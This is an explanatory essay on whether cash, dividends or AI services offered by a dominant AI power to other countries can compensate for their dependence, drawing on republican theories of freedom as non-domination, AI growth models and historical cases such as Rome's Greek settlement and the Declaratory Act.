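# Non-domination and payouts from a dominant AI power

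## What is an AI hegemon offering, and why might the offer not be enough?

An AI hegemon is a state, or a company under its jurisdiction, whose lead in artificial intelligence is so large that no other actor can check it. No state is in that position today. A country that expected to get there would have reason to offer others cash, dividends, cheap AI services or new medicines if they stopped competing. Several AI policy writers have proposed roughly this kind of bargain.

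Payouts from a dominant AI power could make the countries that accept them much richer, but could also leave them dependent on the payer's goodwill. Republican political theory (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) holds that someone who lives at another's mercy is unfree even if the other treats them well. If that is right, and also applies to countries, even a generous payout may leave the recipients without a kind of freedom they have reason to want.

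The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls. Almost everyone else reaches frontier models through cloud services that foreign firms run and foreign governments regulate. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, calls this the N−2 problem because, in a world of N states, all but two have a dependence that either leader can exploit with little or no warning. For example, in June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of the AI company Anthropic's newest models for about three weeks, as Sobhan (2026) reported. But the two leaders can check each other, so neither will be a hegemon unless it pulls away from the other.

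### How a lead could become dominance

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In a negotiation, such an actor could override everyone else or break any promise without being penalized.

Superior weapons are the obvious route. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explores a route that needs no war. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, and if two of them grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. That changes if AI and robots can do the work that people do. Output then buys more labour, the extra labour makes more output, and the larger economy grows at the faster rate. Forethought's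 formula is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the output a country starts with, t is time and k measures the strength of the feedback. Take k = 0.01 and two countries that start at 2 and 1. After 40 years the formula gives 10 and 1.67, so a lead of two to one has become six to one. After 49 years it gives 100 and 1.96. (In year 50 the larger economy becomes infinite, so the formula can only hold for a while.)

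The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth that much, and it raises two objections of its own. First, countries trade, so the relevant size is that of a trading bloc, and a leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Second, followers can copy, which is cheaper than inventing. Forethought finds the copying objection fairly convincing and tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A deal under which other countries drop their own AI programmes would help the leader do this.

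*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND Corporation report by Sytsma (2026), models the disagreement with a leader and a follower who starts 3 to 24 months behind. Using AI widely teaches its developers how to improve it, and better AI is easier to use widely. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gap by imitating the leader. When hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if βρ > λₓλ_z, where β is the strength of learning from use, ρ is the strength with which better technology boosts use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would close by themselves. In one of the report's illustrations, both λs are 0.2 a year and both β and ρ are 0.9. Then βρ is 0.81 and λₓλ_z is 0.04, so the leader pulls away even without AI that improves itself. Self-improvement would speed this up, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says it began in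 roughly the summer of 2026.

Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations, drawing the unknown quantities from wide ranges. Between 39% and 62% of runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responds. In another 20% to 24%, incomes converged, and in the rest they diverged more slowly. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on how wide the ranges are, and the model assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour. They do suggest that a head start of a few months can be enough to produce a very large income gap under many different assumptions. Sytsma models only the capacity to dominate, not the intention, but republicans object to the capacity even when there is no intention to use it.

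### Why the leader would pay

Fear is the most obvious motive on all sides. Goldstein and Salib write that, as the United States and China see their AI race, the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and the loser could be annihilated if a war followed. States that believe this will race, which leaves them less time to make their systems safe. A promise to share the gains makes losing less frightening. Clare, Manning and Dennis include this among the motives for sharing, alongside helping poorer countries grow and countering rivals' influence abroad, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a longer report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

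A secure lead would also give the hegemon more time. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the US government could offer competitors benefits, such as narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence, in exchange for stopping certain high-risk work. It could then use its lead to slow down and test its models properly.

Amodei made the best-known offer in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would keep military superiority as a threat and offer the benefits of powerful AI as an incentive. In a passage quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he hopes that even the coalition's adversaries will eventually do best to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark remarks that Amodei calls this strategy an "entente" while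 others privately call it "hegemony".

The strongest rival seems unlikely to sign. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. The more likely recipients are therefore countries with weaker AI programmes and less bargaining power, where dependence is also the greatest worry. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, instead proposes delaying superintelligence, making AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so that nobody is in a position to make the offer.

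### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The kind of thing the leader hands over matters more than the amount. Michel distinguishes benefit-sharing, which transfers gains from AI without significantly changing the power relations between giver and receiver, from power-sharing, which significantly increases the receiver's relative power. Monetary aid is benefit-sharing, and so is monitored access to a model that the provider can switch off. Power-sharing includes handing over a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let the holder run it independently) or granting a veto over how the leader develops or deploys its next system.

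The post acknowledges that the line between paying another state and sharing power with it is blurry. If the United States made very lucrative payments to another state and could not take them back, even money would start to look like power-sharing. This is right, because a country with a large fortune safely in its own hands can buy chips, hire engineers, build up its defences or walk out of the deal. A country with an equally large allowance can do these things only while the allowance continues. How much power a payment gives therefore depends a good deal on its terms.

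### A country with 100 a year

Suppose a country has an income of 100 units a year and its own frontier AI programme. A hegemon offers it 200 a year to give the programme up. The country accepts and now has 300 a year to spend, while the hegemon keeps the models, the computing power and the military lead. The payment is set high to rule out the objections that the country is poor or the hegemon is stingy.

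Suppose the hegemon has reached the 100-fold gap that Sytsma uses as a marker of extreme divergence, and that the two populations are equal. If the other country's income is 100, the hegemon's is 10,000. Tripling the other country's income costs the hegemon 2% of its own and leaves it with 9,800 against 300, still nearly 33 times as much. By michel's test this is benefit-sharing. The payment greatly raises the recipient's standard of living but hardly changes the balance of power, except that the recipient no longer has an AI programme. This matters because, in Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by acting later, so a country that leaves the race for some years may not be able to rejoin it on similar terms.

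### The argument, step by step

The republican objection to this deal relies on the idea of uncontrolled power, meaning power that its holder can use at will and that the people subject to it have no way to check.

1. A party is free only if it is not subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in its choices.
2. The payout leaves the hegemon's uncontrolled power over the recipient in place.
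3. So the payout does not restore the recipient's freedom.
4. So the payout cannot fully make up for what the recipient gave up.

Step 1 comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a leading figure in the revival of the republican idea of freedom. It raises the questions of what makes a power dominating even if nobody ever uses it, and whether a whole country, as opposed to a person, can be dominated. Step 2 is a claim about the deal. Testing it means asking what power the hegemon would keep over the countries it pays, why the payment would not end their dependence, and whether the objection holds even if abuse is very unlikely or impossible.

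Step 3 follows from the first two, except that "restore" suggests the country was free before it signed. A country that was already far behind may have been at the hegemon's mercy anyway, in which case it gave up a chance, perhaps a slim one, of escaping the hegemon's power. The objection is therefore strongest for countries whose programmes had some real prospect of giving them a check on the hegemon.

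Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. When an insurer pays for a stolen car, the owner doesn't get the car back but may still have no complaint. To get from "not restored" to "not fully made up for", one has to add that no sum of money covers the loss of freedom, or at least that 200 a year doesn't. Whether to add that depends on one's moral theory. Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one with the greatest expected total well-being. On this view, freedom counts to the extent that it makes lives go better, so enough money could in principle outweigh its loss. Contractualism is the view that an arrangement is right if one could justify it to each person affected, and none of them could reasonably reject it. It considers people's complaints one at a time, so a large total gain does not automatically answer the complaint of someone who has to live under the hegemon's power.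 Step 4 therefore depends on whether a utilitarian would take the payment and whether the recipients could reasonably reject the bargain. If step 4 holds, there is still the practical question of what the hegemon would have to share besides money.

### Who has argued this before

Few people have made this argument, and nobody has made it in quite this form. The published work on AI and republican freedom is mostly about machines and companies. Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) comes closest. It imagines a superintelligent AI that treats humanity kindly, and argues that we would still be its slaves because only its own wish not to harm us would protect us from it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the same argument about a benevolent superintelligent governor that citizens have no effective way to contest, and *Digital Domination* (2025)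 makes a broader case for bringing republican liberty into debates about AI. None of the three is about a payment from one state to another.

Most people who write about payments come from AI policy and rarely use republican vocabulary, but they have noticed the problem. Clare and colleagues warn that some sharing schemes could create dependencies that leading states might use to influence the recipients, and add that a leading state with geopolitical aims may see this as an advantage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that schemes designed around American interests risk concentrating power further.

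The four steps combine these two bodies of work, which requires some care. Sparrow can assume that the superintelligence would thwart any limit humans tried to put on it, because the writers he is answering assume the same. A hegemon state is different because it has courts and perhaps voters, may have allies it wants to keep, and can sign treaties, though it might not keep them. Some of these things might restrain it. Whether such restraint would make the recipients any freer depends on what exactly Pettit means by domination.

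## What makes a power dominating even if it is never used?

Suppose a slave has a well-meaning master who mostly leaves him alone, though the law lets the master whip him, sell him or work him as he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry uses a case like this to separate two ideas of freedom. If freedom is non-interference, meaning that you are free as long as nobody gets in the way of your choices, the slave has a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. If he learns to stay on his master's good side, he becomes freer as the master interferes less.

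Republican philosophers argue that a slave whose tact has made his life better is still as much a slave as before. They define freedom as non-domination, which means that you are free as long as nobody holds an uncontrolled power to interfere in your choices, whether or not the holder ever uses it. A kinder master therefore doesn't make the slave any freer. Reducing the master's power would, for example through a law that limits what he may do or a way for the slave to leave. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave himself, wrote that he hated slavery, "not its mere incidents".

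Pettit relies heavily on the case of the "lucky slave", whose master never interferes. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, notes that Pettit rejects the non-interference view because it cannot explain why such a slave is unfree. But so much is wrong with slavery that our horror at it could have other sources. Laborde (2025), in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, points out that owners could treat enslaved people as things to buy, sell and kill, and that dependence on a master's will was not the worst part of their fate. She suspects that talk of benevolent masters helped to hide this. Other critics say that only the probability of interference matters. A milder relationship, without ownership, would be a fairer test of whether unused power matters in itself.

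### Open doors and a doorkeeper

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, also gives an argument that doesn't rely on the example of slaves. He starts with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who thought that people are unfree only if something stops them from doing what they want to do. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century defender of freedom as non-interference, pointed out that on this view a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin compared options to doors and held that all of them have to be open, including the ones you don't want to go through.

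Pettit imagines that every door is open to you, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion. You go where you like only because he lets you. Pettit calls this standby control and thinks it makes you unfree even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door.

The shrewd slave resembles Berlin's prisoner, because both seem to become free merely by adapting to their situation. But Berlin could reply that the prison door stays locked whatever the prisoner wants, while the slave's tact keeps open some doors that the master would otherwise have shut. Moving from Berlin's view to Pettit's requires believing that a door isn't open in the way that matters if it stays open only by someone's favour. The examples make that belief attractive, but they don't prove it.

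### What counts as interference

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit set three conditions for domination. The dominating agent must be able to interfere, it must be able to do so arbitrarily, and the interference must affect some of the choices open to the other party. McBride's *Freedom as non-domination* (2015) quotes a shorter version, "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". Critics have disputed every part of the definition, and Pettit revisits it in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a New York University seminar.

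In the 2026 paper, an agent interferes in your choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one, misrepresents it to you, or credibly threatens to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry uses the example of a bicycle. Someone who crushes your bike removes the option of riding it, someone who slashes the tyre replaces it with the option of riding after a repair, and someone who convinces you that only idiots ride bikes misrepresents the option.

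The usual way to replace an option is to attach a penalty to it. According to Pettit's 2024 chapter, a reward you can refuse leaves all your old options in place and adds one, which is to do what is rewarded and take the money. A reward you can't refuse changes your options just as a penalty would, however welcome it is. So a hegemon that offers a country 200 a year does not interfere by making the offer, as long as the country can really say no. In that case, the republican complaint has to be about the power the hegemon holds over the country.

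### Capacity and mere possibility

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that republicans worry about what could happen instead of what does happen. If the possibility of interference is enough to dominate someone, he argues, domination is everywhere, because enough other people could always gang up on you.

Pettit answers that it matters whether the power already exists. If an agent has the means to interfere with you now and knows it, it dominates you, however unlikely it is to act. If an agent might only gain such a power in the future, it doesn't dominate you yet, and you should worry only as much as that event is probable. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each knows that the others would back him up if he told you to get out, but not if each would join in without knowing that the others feel the same way.

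The same distinction applies to the AI race. For now, hegemony is only a possibility. If one country gets far ahead of the others, on Pettit's account its domination of them starts then, even if it never uses its lead. A state can dominate others in narrower ways long before that, for instance through the cloud services they depend on. The weaker party doesn't need to know that the other has this power. Someone who finds out years later that a neighbour could have ruined him at any time was unfree during those years.

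### What "arbitrary" means

Power can be arbitrary even when its use is predictable. Republicans think a shrewd slave who can predict exactly what his master will do is no freer for it. In 1997 Pettit held that interference was arbitrary unless it had to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves would state them. He later came to prefer the language of control. In the newer version, as Moen (2023) puts it in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, you are free insofar as no other agent has a power of uncontrolled interference over you, so that nobody can interfere simply as they please.

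The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the newer term as a clearer word for the same idea. McBride thinks the newer account goes further, because it gives a larger part to something like collective self-rule. The difference might matter for a guardian whom a court forces to serve his wards' interests, although the wards have no say. The court's control is enough to make his power non-arbitrary if such power only has to track the wards' interests, but not if the wards themselves must control it.

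Pettit also warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. A magistrate whose foolish rulings will be overturned by a higher court has some power to interfere for bad reasons, but others check it. A wise king who answers to nobody has unchecked power, even if he never does anything foolish, and Pettit's theory is about the king's kind of power. If "arbitrary" meant "unjustified", we would have to agree on what justice requires before we could tell who dominates whom. A hegemon could also easily defend itself by saying that it only ever steps in for good reasons. That defence fails on Pettit's definition, because the hegemon's power would still be unchecked.

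### From a dominated choice to a dominated person

Pettit uses what he calls the basic liberties to distinguish a power that makes a person unfree from a power over some minor choice, such as a stronger man's power to take your favourite seat in a café. The basic liberties are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing your own affairs, speaking and associating with others, moving house, getting resources and making contracts. They vary between societies, and the law has to define them so that everyone can exercise them at the same time. You are a free person if you have adequate security against other people's power to interfere in these choices, and as much security as your fellow citizens have. Who would hold these liberties if the weaker party were a country is a separate question.

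Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to decide how much security is adequate. You have enough if you can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test depends on whether you have such a reason, not on whether you feel afraid, so a timid person who cringes at everyone may be fully free, while a slave who fears nobody is still a slave. Pettit also sets aside deference that comes from wanting someone's affection or patronage. A government that flatters a rich donor in the hope of a larger grant does not fail the test for that reason, but one that keeps quiet because the donor could ruin it does. Protection doesn't have to be perfect. Trivial penalties don't matter, and the prospect of being shunned is sometimes enough to keep the rich from bullying others.

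The historian Quentin Skinner, whose work did much to revive this idea of freedom, argues in *Liberty as Independence* (2025) that before asking whether you can act freely, we have to ask whether you are a free person, meaning someone who is not subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A law can forbid a free person from doing something without changing that status. Someone who is subject to arbitrary power never acts freely, because everything they do needs their master's permission, even if he gives it silently. The book is mostly a history of how this view declined. Skinner argues that English speakers widely accepted it until the late eighteenth century, when conservatives in Britain, alarmed by the American and French revolutions, took up the rival idea that liberty is simply the absence of restraint.

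Skinner differs from Pettit mainly over words and history. He avoids the label "republican" because many people who held this view had no objection to a king. He finds that they rarely spoke of non-domination and never explained arbitrariness in terms of whether power tracks people's interests. In *Quentin Skinner on Liberty*, a conversation with Mounk, he traces the word to the Latin *arbitrium* and takes arbitrary power to be power that follows only its holder's will. Pettit prefers "independency" to "independence", which he thinks suggests self-sufficiency. Skinner doesn't mean self-sufficiency either, since he says we all depend on the goodwill of our friends and this doesn't make us less free.

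Laborde thinks the older republican writers often failed to distinguish dependence from domination. The proudly independent male citizen depended on the women who raised and fed him, and she argues that the tradition should have attacked unequal, arbitrary power, not dependence itself. This correction is useful for the case of payouts, since a country isn't unfree merely because it buys its medicines or its AI abroad. Laborde also asks whether the Romans' sharp line between free and unfree can be kept once we accept that dependence comes in degrees. Most contemporary republicans accept that it does, so they have to explain what makes domination greater or smaller.

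### The worker who might speak out

The political theorist Frank Lovett gave the most systematic answer in a 2010 book, which Cotton explains in *Lovett’s Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*. Domination can occur only in what Lovett calls a social relationship, in which one party's best choice depends on what the other does. A newspaper buyer and seller at a busy station aren't in one, because neither charm nor rudeness will change the price. Within a social relationship, Lovett looks at the weaker party's exit cost (what it would lose by leaving), the imbalance of power, and how arbitrary the stronger party's power is.

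Pettit's milder example can be tested against all three. A worker's employer has the power to fire him if he speaks out for or against the government. At election time the employer lets him say what he likes, and he does. On the republican view he has been given latitude but still lacks liberty, because he speaks with his employer's permission. The power to fire him is a power of interference, since the employer can use it to replace the option "speak out" with "speak out and lose your job". It is also largely a power to stop paying him.

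How much a boss's power to fire a worker matters to the worker depends on his exit cost. Suppose he earns 3,000 a month. If he could start an equally good job in two weeks, being fired would cost him about 1,500, and he can speak freely. If he would need a year to find work at 2,000 a month, he would lose 36,000 in that year and 1,000 a month after it, and he will probably watch what he says. Lovett thinks an independently wealthy employee is not dominated at all, however hard he works to please his boss. He therefore recommends an unconditional basic income, so that anyone can afford to quit. So republicans don't object to payouts as such. The basic income reduces the boss's power because it doesn't come from the boss and continues after the worker leaves.

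Suppose a worker is the only engineer who understands his firm's main product, so his leaving would hurt the firm as badly as being fired would hurt him. In 2010 Lovett thought that domination required unequal power, but by 2022 an example from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt had changed his mind. Two equally fast gunslingers meet in a place without law, and either can kill the other at will. Lovett now accepts that they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees, arguing that the complaint against masters was always about unequal status, which the gunslingers don't have. If Schmidt is right, two AI powers that can each ruin the other are not free either, even if fear makes them behave well. The engineer is in a similar position, because his boss has a strong reason to put up with the engineer's opinions but no rule requires him to.

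An employer's power to dismiss workers is arbitrary to the extent that the employer can use it at will. A contract might limit this power by listing the permitted grounds for dismissal, a law might protect political speech, and a tribunal might hear workers' complaints. Cotton notes that even an ordinary employer is more constrained than a slave owner, because of workplace regulations and the need to make a profit.

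A promise from the employer not to use this power is not enough to end the domination. Mounk gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who disavowed the rights that the law gave him over Harriet Taylor and her property when he married her. As Mill knew, the disavowal had no legal effect, so he kept the rights however sincerely he rejected them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans in Pettit's line deny that self-restraint by the powerful can even reduce domination. Taylor was surely better off than the wife of a man who intended to use his rights, and Pettit can grant this while still holding that she was no freer.

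Lovett's 2010 account makes dependence a necessary condition of domination, so people who would lose nothing by leaving are not dominated. Cotton points out that workers lose nothing by resigning in a perfectly competitive labour market, so it is hard to object on Lovett's theory to anything a boss does there. He also complains that the theory gives no reason to prefer a basic income, which makes leaving easier, to a ban on contracts that give bosses such power. Both would end the domination, but they distribute money and work quite differently.

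### When power does not dominate

Some critics think the theory counts too many people as dominating. Parents and carers could easily hurt the people they look after, so the theory seems to imply that they all dominate them. Pettit accepts that in a world without laws even loving parents would dominate their children. But laws against abuse reduce the domination by attaching risks and penalties to the use of that power, even though harm remains physically possible.

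You can remain free when someone interferes with you, if you control the interference. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return the key early, he is interfering with her, but on her instructions.

The state is a harder case, because it taxes and imprisons people whether they like it or not. Pettit identifies three powers that would make a state dominate its citizens: to stop them from leaving, to treat like cases differently, and to impose whatever uniform laws it wishes. He thinks a constitutional right to leave would deal with the power to keep people in, and the rule of law and independent courts would restrain unequal treatment. Citizens' control over the laws themselves requires elections and the chance for anyone to contest government actions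 in the courts, the media or the streets.

To protect each person and not just the majority, this system has to pass what Pettit calls the tough-luck test. If the state builds a prison near your house, you should have good reason to think that this was bad luck and not the result of officials' ill will towards you.

Kolodny objects that a people strong enough to control the state would be strong enough to dominate any single citizen. Pettit replies that the people can act together only through the plans that their institutions give them, such as voting. For example, drivers who all follow the rules of the road collectively avoid collisions, but that doesn't give them the collective power to attack cyclists. This reply works better against the worry that the people are a single master than against the worry about permanent minorities, who lose vote after vote. Skinner admits that someone in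 the minority lives under laws they didn't consent to, and that his tradition may not have faced this properly. Pettit calls his remarks sketchy and says they are meant to show only that the idea is coherent.

Republicans also disagree about who must control the power. Lovett thinks power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it, whoever wrote them. He imagines a dominant group that writes down its privileges and lets independent judges enforce them. The arrangement is still bad for everyone else, but he counts it as less domination. In 2010 he even allowed that apartheid might have stopped being domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. On Pettit's democratic view, the people who live under the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly.

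The disagreement between Lovett and Pettit matters when a hegemon writes its own rules for dealing with the countries it pays and lets an independent court enforce them. Lovett could call that a real gain in freedom, but Pettit would ask whether the recipients helped make the rules or have any way to contest them. A democratic hegemon might meet Pettit's standard at home, since its citizens can vote and go to court. Foreigners can't vote in its elections and may have no standing in its courts, so the same state could leave its own citizens free and still hold unchecked power over people abroad.

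## Can a whole country be dominated?

The Roman republic held this kind of power over people abroad. In 196 BC its general Flamininus, who had just defeated Philip V of Macedon, announced at the Isthmian Games near Corinth that the Greeks would be free. They would have no taxes or garrisons and would keep their ancestral laws, and the crowd cheered loudly, as Eckstein (1990) recounts in *Polybius, the Achaeans, and the 'Freedom of the Greeks'*. The promise remained a declaration of intent until the legions left two years later, according to *Livy History of Rome*, a commentary on Livy's text.

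In Livy's account, an envoy called Menippus argues against Rome's promise of freedom, telling a meeting of Greeks in 192 BC that everything has come under Rome's control. Real liberty, he says, stands by its own strength and doesn't depend on anyone else's will. By that standard, even cities without taxes or garrisons lacked real liberty, because they were free only with Rome's permission. Skinner reads Livy as calling for arbitrary power to be outlawed.

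Menippus spoke for King Antiochus, who wanted allies against Rome, so he was not a neutral witness. Cities that accepted the king's help would have depended on his goodwill instead of Rome's. But Menippus had a point about Rome. It sent its legions back to fight Antiochus, and fifty years after Flamininus's announcement a Roman army destroyed Corinth.

Arena, in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome*, disputes Skinner's reading. She argues that in Livy's time the Latin *arbitrium* rarely meant mere whim. An arbiter in a Roman lawsuit had more discretion than a judge, but people expected him to use it as a good man would, by shared standards of fairness. The Romans relied on the power-holder's virtue and didn't ask whether the people under him could control him. If Arena is right, a hegemon that pointed to its own good character would be closer to Roman thinking than Pettit is, and the demand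 for outside checks comes more from later readers. Livy would then give republicans less support, though the demand could still be right.

### A penny and the last penny

In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on printed paper and legal documents in its American colonies. On the same day it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed the power to make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". Parliament had withdrawn the tax but kept the power to impose another. The colonists paid much less tax than people in Britain, so their complaint is hard to understand if freedom is measured by actual burdens.

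Joseph Priestley, the chemist and dissenting minister, wrote in a 1769 pamphlet that the power that let Parliament take one penny from the colonists also let it take their last penny. The colonists could only petition against such taxes. A penny tax cost a colonist with £100 almost nothing, but Priestley worried about the other 23,999 pence.

Richard Price, another dissenting minister, turned this into a theory of national freedom in his *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776). He wrote that a country subject to another country's legislature, in which it has no voice, "cannot be said to be governed by its own will" (quoted in Wood 2015, *Republican International Relations*). The next year he added that people under a master are not free, however kindly he treats them, and that the same is true of communities. He considered liberty that someone else can grant and take back at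 will a kind of slavery.

Many of the people who used this language owned slaves. In Hoekstra and Skinner's *The liberties of the ancients* (2018), a published roundtable, Hoekstra gives the example of William Penn, a slaveholder who wrote that obedience without liberty is slavery. Hoekstra worries that people who call political subjection slavery may find it harder to put those in real slavery first. The worry also applies to payouts. A country that takes 200 a year from an AI hegemon has not been enslaved, and for the republican argument to hold, it only has to share one feature of the slave's position, dependence on an unchecked will.

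John Lind, a lawyer who defended the British government, answered Price within months. He borrowed his friend Jeremy Bentham's definition of liberty as the absence of coercion. All laws coerce, so the useful questions are how much a law coerces and whether the benefit is worth it. On this view, a power that Parliament never uses takes away no liberty.

Lind's definition lets us sensibly compare a lightly taxed colony with a heavily taxed Britain. However, it can explain the anger over the Declaratory Act only as an expectation of more taxes. Some colonists surely did expect them, and that was a good reason to be angry. But Priestley and Price objected to Parliament's power over the colonies even if the new taxes never came.

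The theologian William Paley made the most careful reply in his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). Some writers had defined liberty as security against bad laws as well as their absence, and Paley thought they had confused liberty with its safeguards. If a despot looked after his people as carefully as an elected assembly would, he wrote, they would be just as free. He also thought that liberty should not be defined as something nobody can have, because such a definition would stir up complaints that even the best government could not remove. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* points out that Pettit discussed these remarks at length in his 1997 book.

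Paley's point about safeguards mostly restates the disagreement, since republicans think a certain kind of security is part of what being free means. His point about impossible standards is harder to answer. Republicans can say that law within a country can protect a worker from his boss well enough, if not perfectly. Countries have no government above them to protect them in this way.

### Pettit's law of peoples

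Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, assumes that the world will continue to consist of states, because a state that abolished itself would only let another take its territory. He argues that in such a world each people should control its own state, and no people should be under the uncontrolled power of an outside body.

The demand for popular control rules out even a benevolent empire. Pettit imagines a colonial government that protects its subjects very well from one another. They could look their neighbours and employers in the eye, but nothing would oblige the government to keep protecting them.

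His list of outside bodies that can dominate a people includes stronger states, multinational companies, churches, terrorist networks and treaty organisations such as the World Bank. It therefore makes little difference whether an AI hegemon is a government or a company. Such bodies interfere with a people by changing the options of the state that acts for it, as sanctions do when they penalise a state for annexing territory. A company can threaten to move its factories unless taxes fall. An international agency can threaten to withhold assistance, which is the example closest to a payout.

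A country, like a person, can't be free to do whatever it likes. Pettit therefore proposes a list of sovereign liberties, the counterpart of a citizen's basic liberties. These are choices that every people could make at the same time, protected by an international order that defines them. They don't include attacking other countries, overfishing shared seas, or adding to common dangers such as climate change and antibiotic resistance.

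Whether building frontier AI belongs on the list matters for the payout. If a race between many countries would endanger everyone, then building it looks more like overfishing than like setting one's own taxes, and a country that gave it up might lose nothing that a free people is entitled to. Pettit also distinguishes constraints that a people endorses, as in a treaty, from those that outsiders impose. So the hegemon has a decent defence of the ban, but it would have trouble defending its own exemption, because a liberty that only one country may exercise fails Pettit's condition too. The recipient's main complaint is that once it has no programme and the hegemon has no rival, the hegemon may be able to interfere with choices that would be on anybody's list, such as which laws to pass and whom to trade with.

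Pettit uses the straight-talk test to judge whether a people has enough protection. Representatives of different countries should be able to deal plainly with each other, with nobody forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". Priestley's petitioning colonists fail the test, and so would a finance minister who rewrites every speech about AI for fear of losing next year's payment. Pettit admits that the test is less vivid than looking people in the eye. It is also harder to apply, because diplomats flatter and keep quiet for many reasons.

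### Do dictatorships have a claim?

Pettit extends this protection only to representative states. These are states that their people control democratically, though he is willing to include some undemocratic states that do not oppress anyone. Oppressive states, and states too weak to provide basic services, have no claim of their own. He thinks it would be madness to treat the independence of a murderous regime as an ideal, and he allows that outside domination of such a regime may sometimes be welcome. But he holds that every people has a claim against outside domination, whatever its state is like.

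Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, argues that if every people has the claim, every state has to be protected. She starts with what it means to dominate a group, using a theory of group decisions that Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List. Suppose three ministers vote on an AI payout, and all agree that the country should accept only if the offer is both safe and generous.

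| | Safe? | Generous? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a cabinet of three, most ministers think the offer is safe, most think it is generous, and most want to turn it down. To be consistent, the cabinet has to decide which of these votes will bind it. If it follows the majority views on safety and generosity, it accepts an offer that two of the three ministers would refuse. The cabinet's decision is therefore distinct from its members' separate opinions, and an outsider could control it without controlling any of them in private life. But a cabinet consists only of its ministers, and on Gädeke's account, whoever dominates a group dominates its members in what they do together.

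Her examples are an orchestra choosing to play Mahler's Fifth and a country choosing to provide free health care. Nobody can make these choices alone. A country under an outside power might drop its health plan and cut spending because it expects that power to prefer this. Its citizens could all be secure in their own affairs and still be dominated as a people.

Arena explains that in Roman law a grown son stayed under his father's legal power and could own nothing, but he could hold high public office. When the elder Fabius rode up to his son, who was consul that year, the lictor ordered him to get off his horse. The father obeyed and praised his son for it. Citizens of a dominated country may be in the reverse position, independent in private but dependent when they act together.

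It is less obvious that people under a dictator act together at all. Gädeke accepts that they may not control what their state does, but points out that they could still take it over. She imagines a small country, A, which has a brutal dictator and a much stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a free state, but they can carry out only the plans that B likes or doesn't mind. B's power therefore limited A's people even before the revolution, because it limited what any revolution could achieve. Gädeke makes a similar point about lenders who demand reforms in return for urgent loans. Citizens can protest against the lenders, but they can't take control of them as they might of their own government.

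Pettit could reply that a revolution may never come, while outside control of a dictator could protect people now. Gädeke answers that even an oppressive state may act for its citizens in some ways, for instance by keeping the currency stable, and that outside domination often strengthens the local elites who oppress them. Most importantly, someone has to decide which states deserve to be dominated, and a powerful state that decides this for itself is already using unchecked power. She accepts that outsiders may sometimes interfere, but only under institutions that the affected people share in.

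The last answer is her best, and it counts against a hegemon that appoints itself guardian of other countries' citizens. But it doesn't show that foreign domination is always worse than domination by one's own ruler. People facing a massacre may reasonably prefer a foreign protector to their own ruler, even if they can control neither.

### Domination without a master

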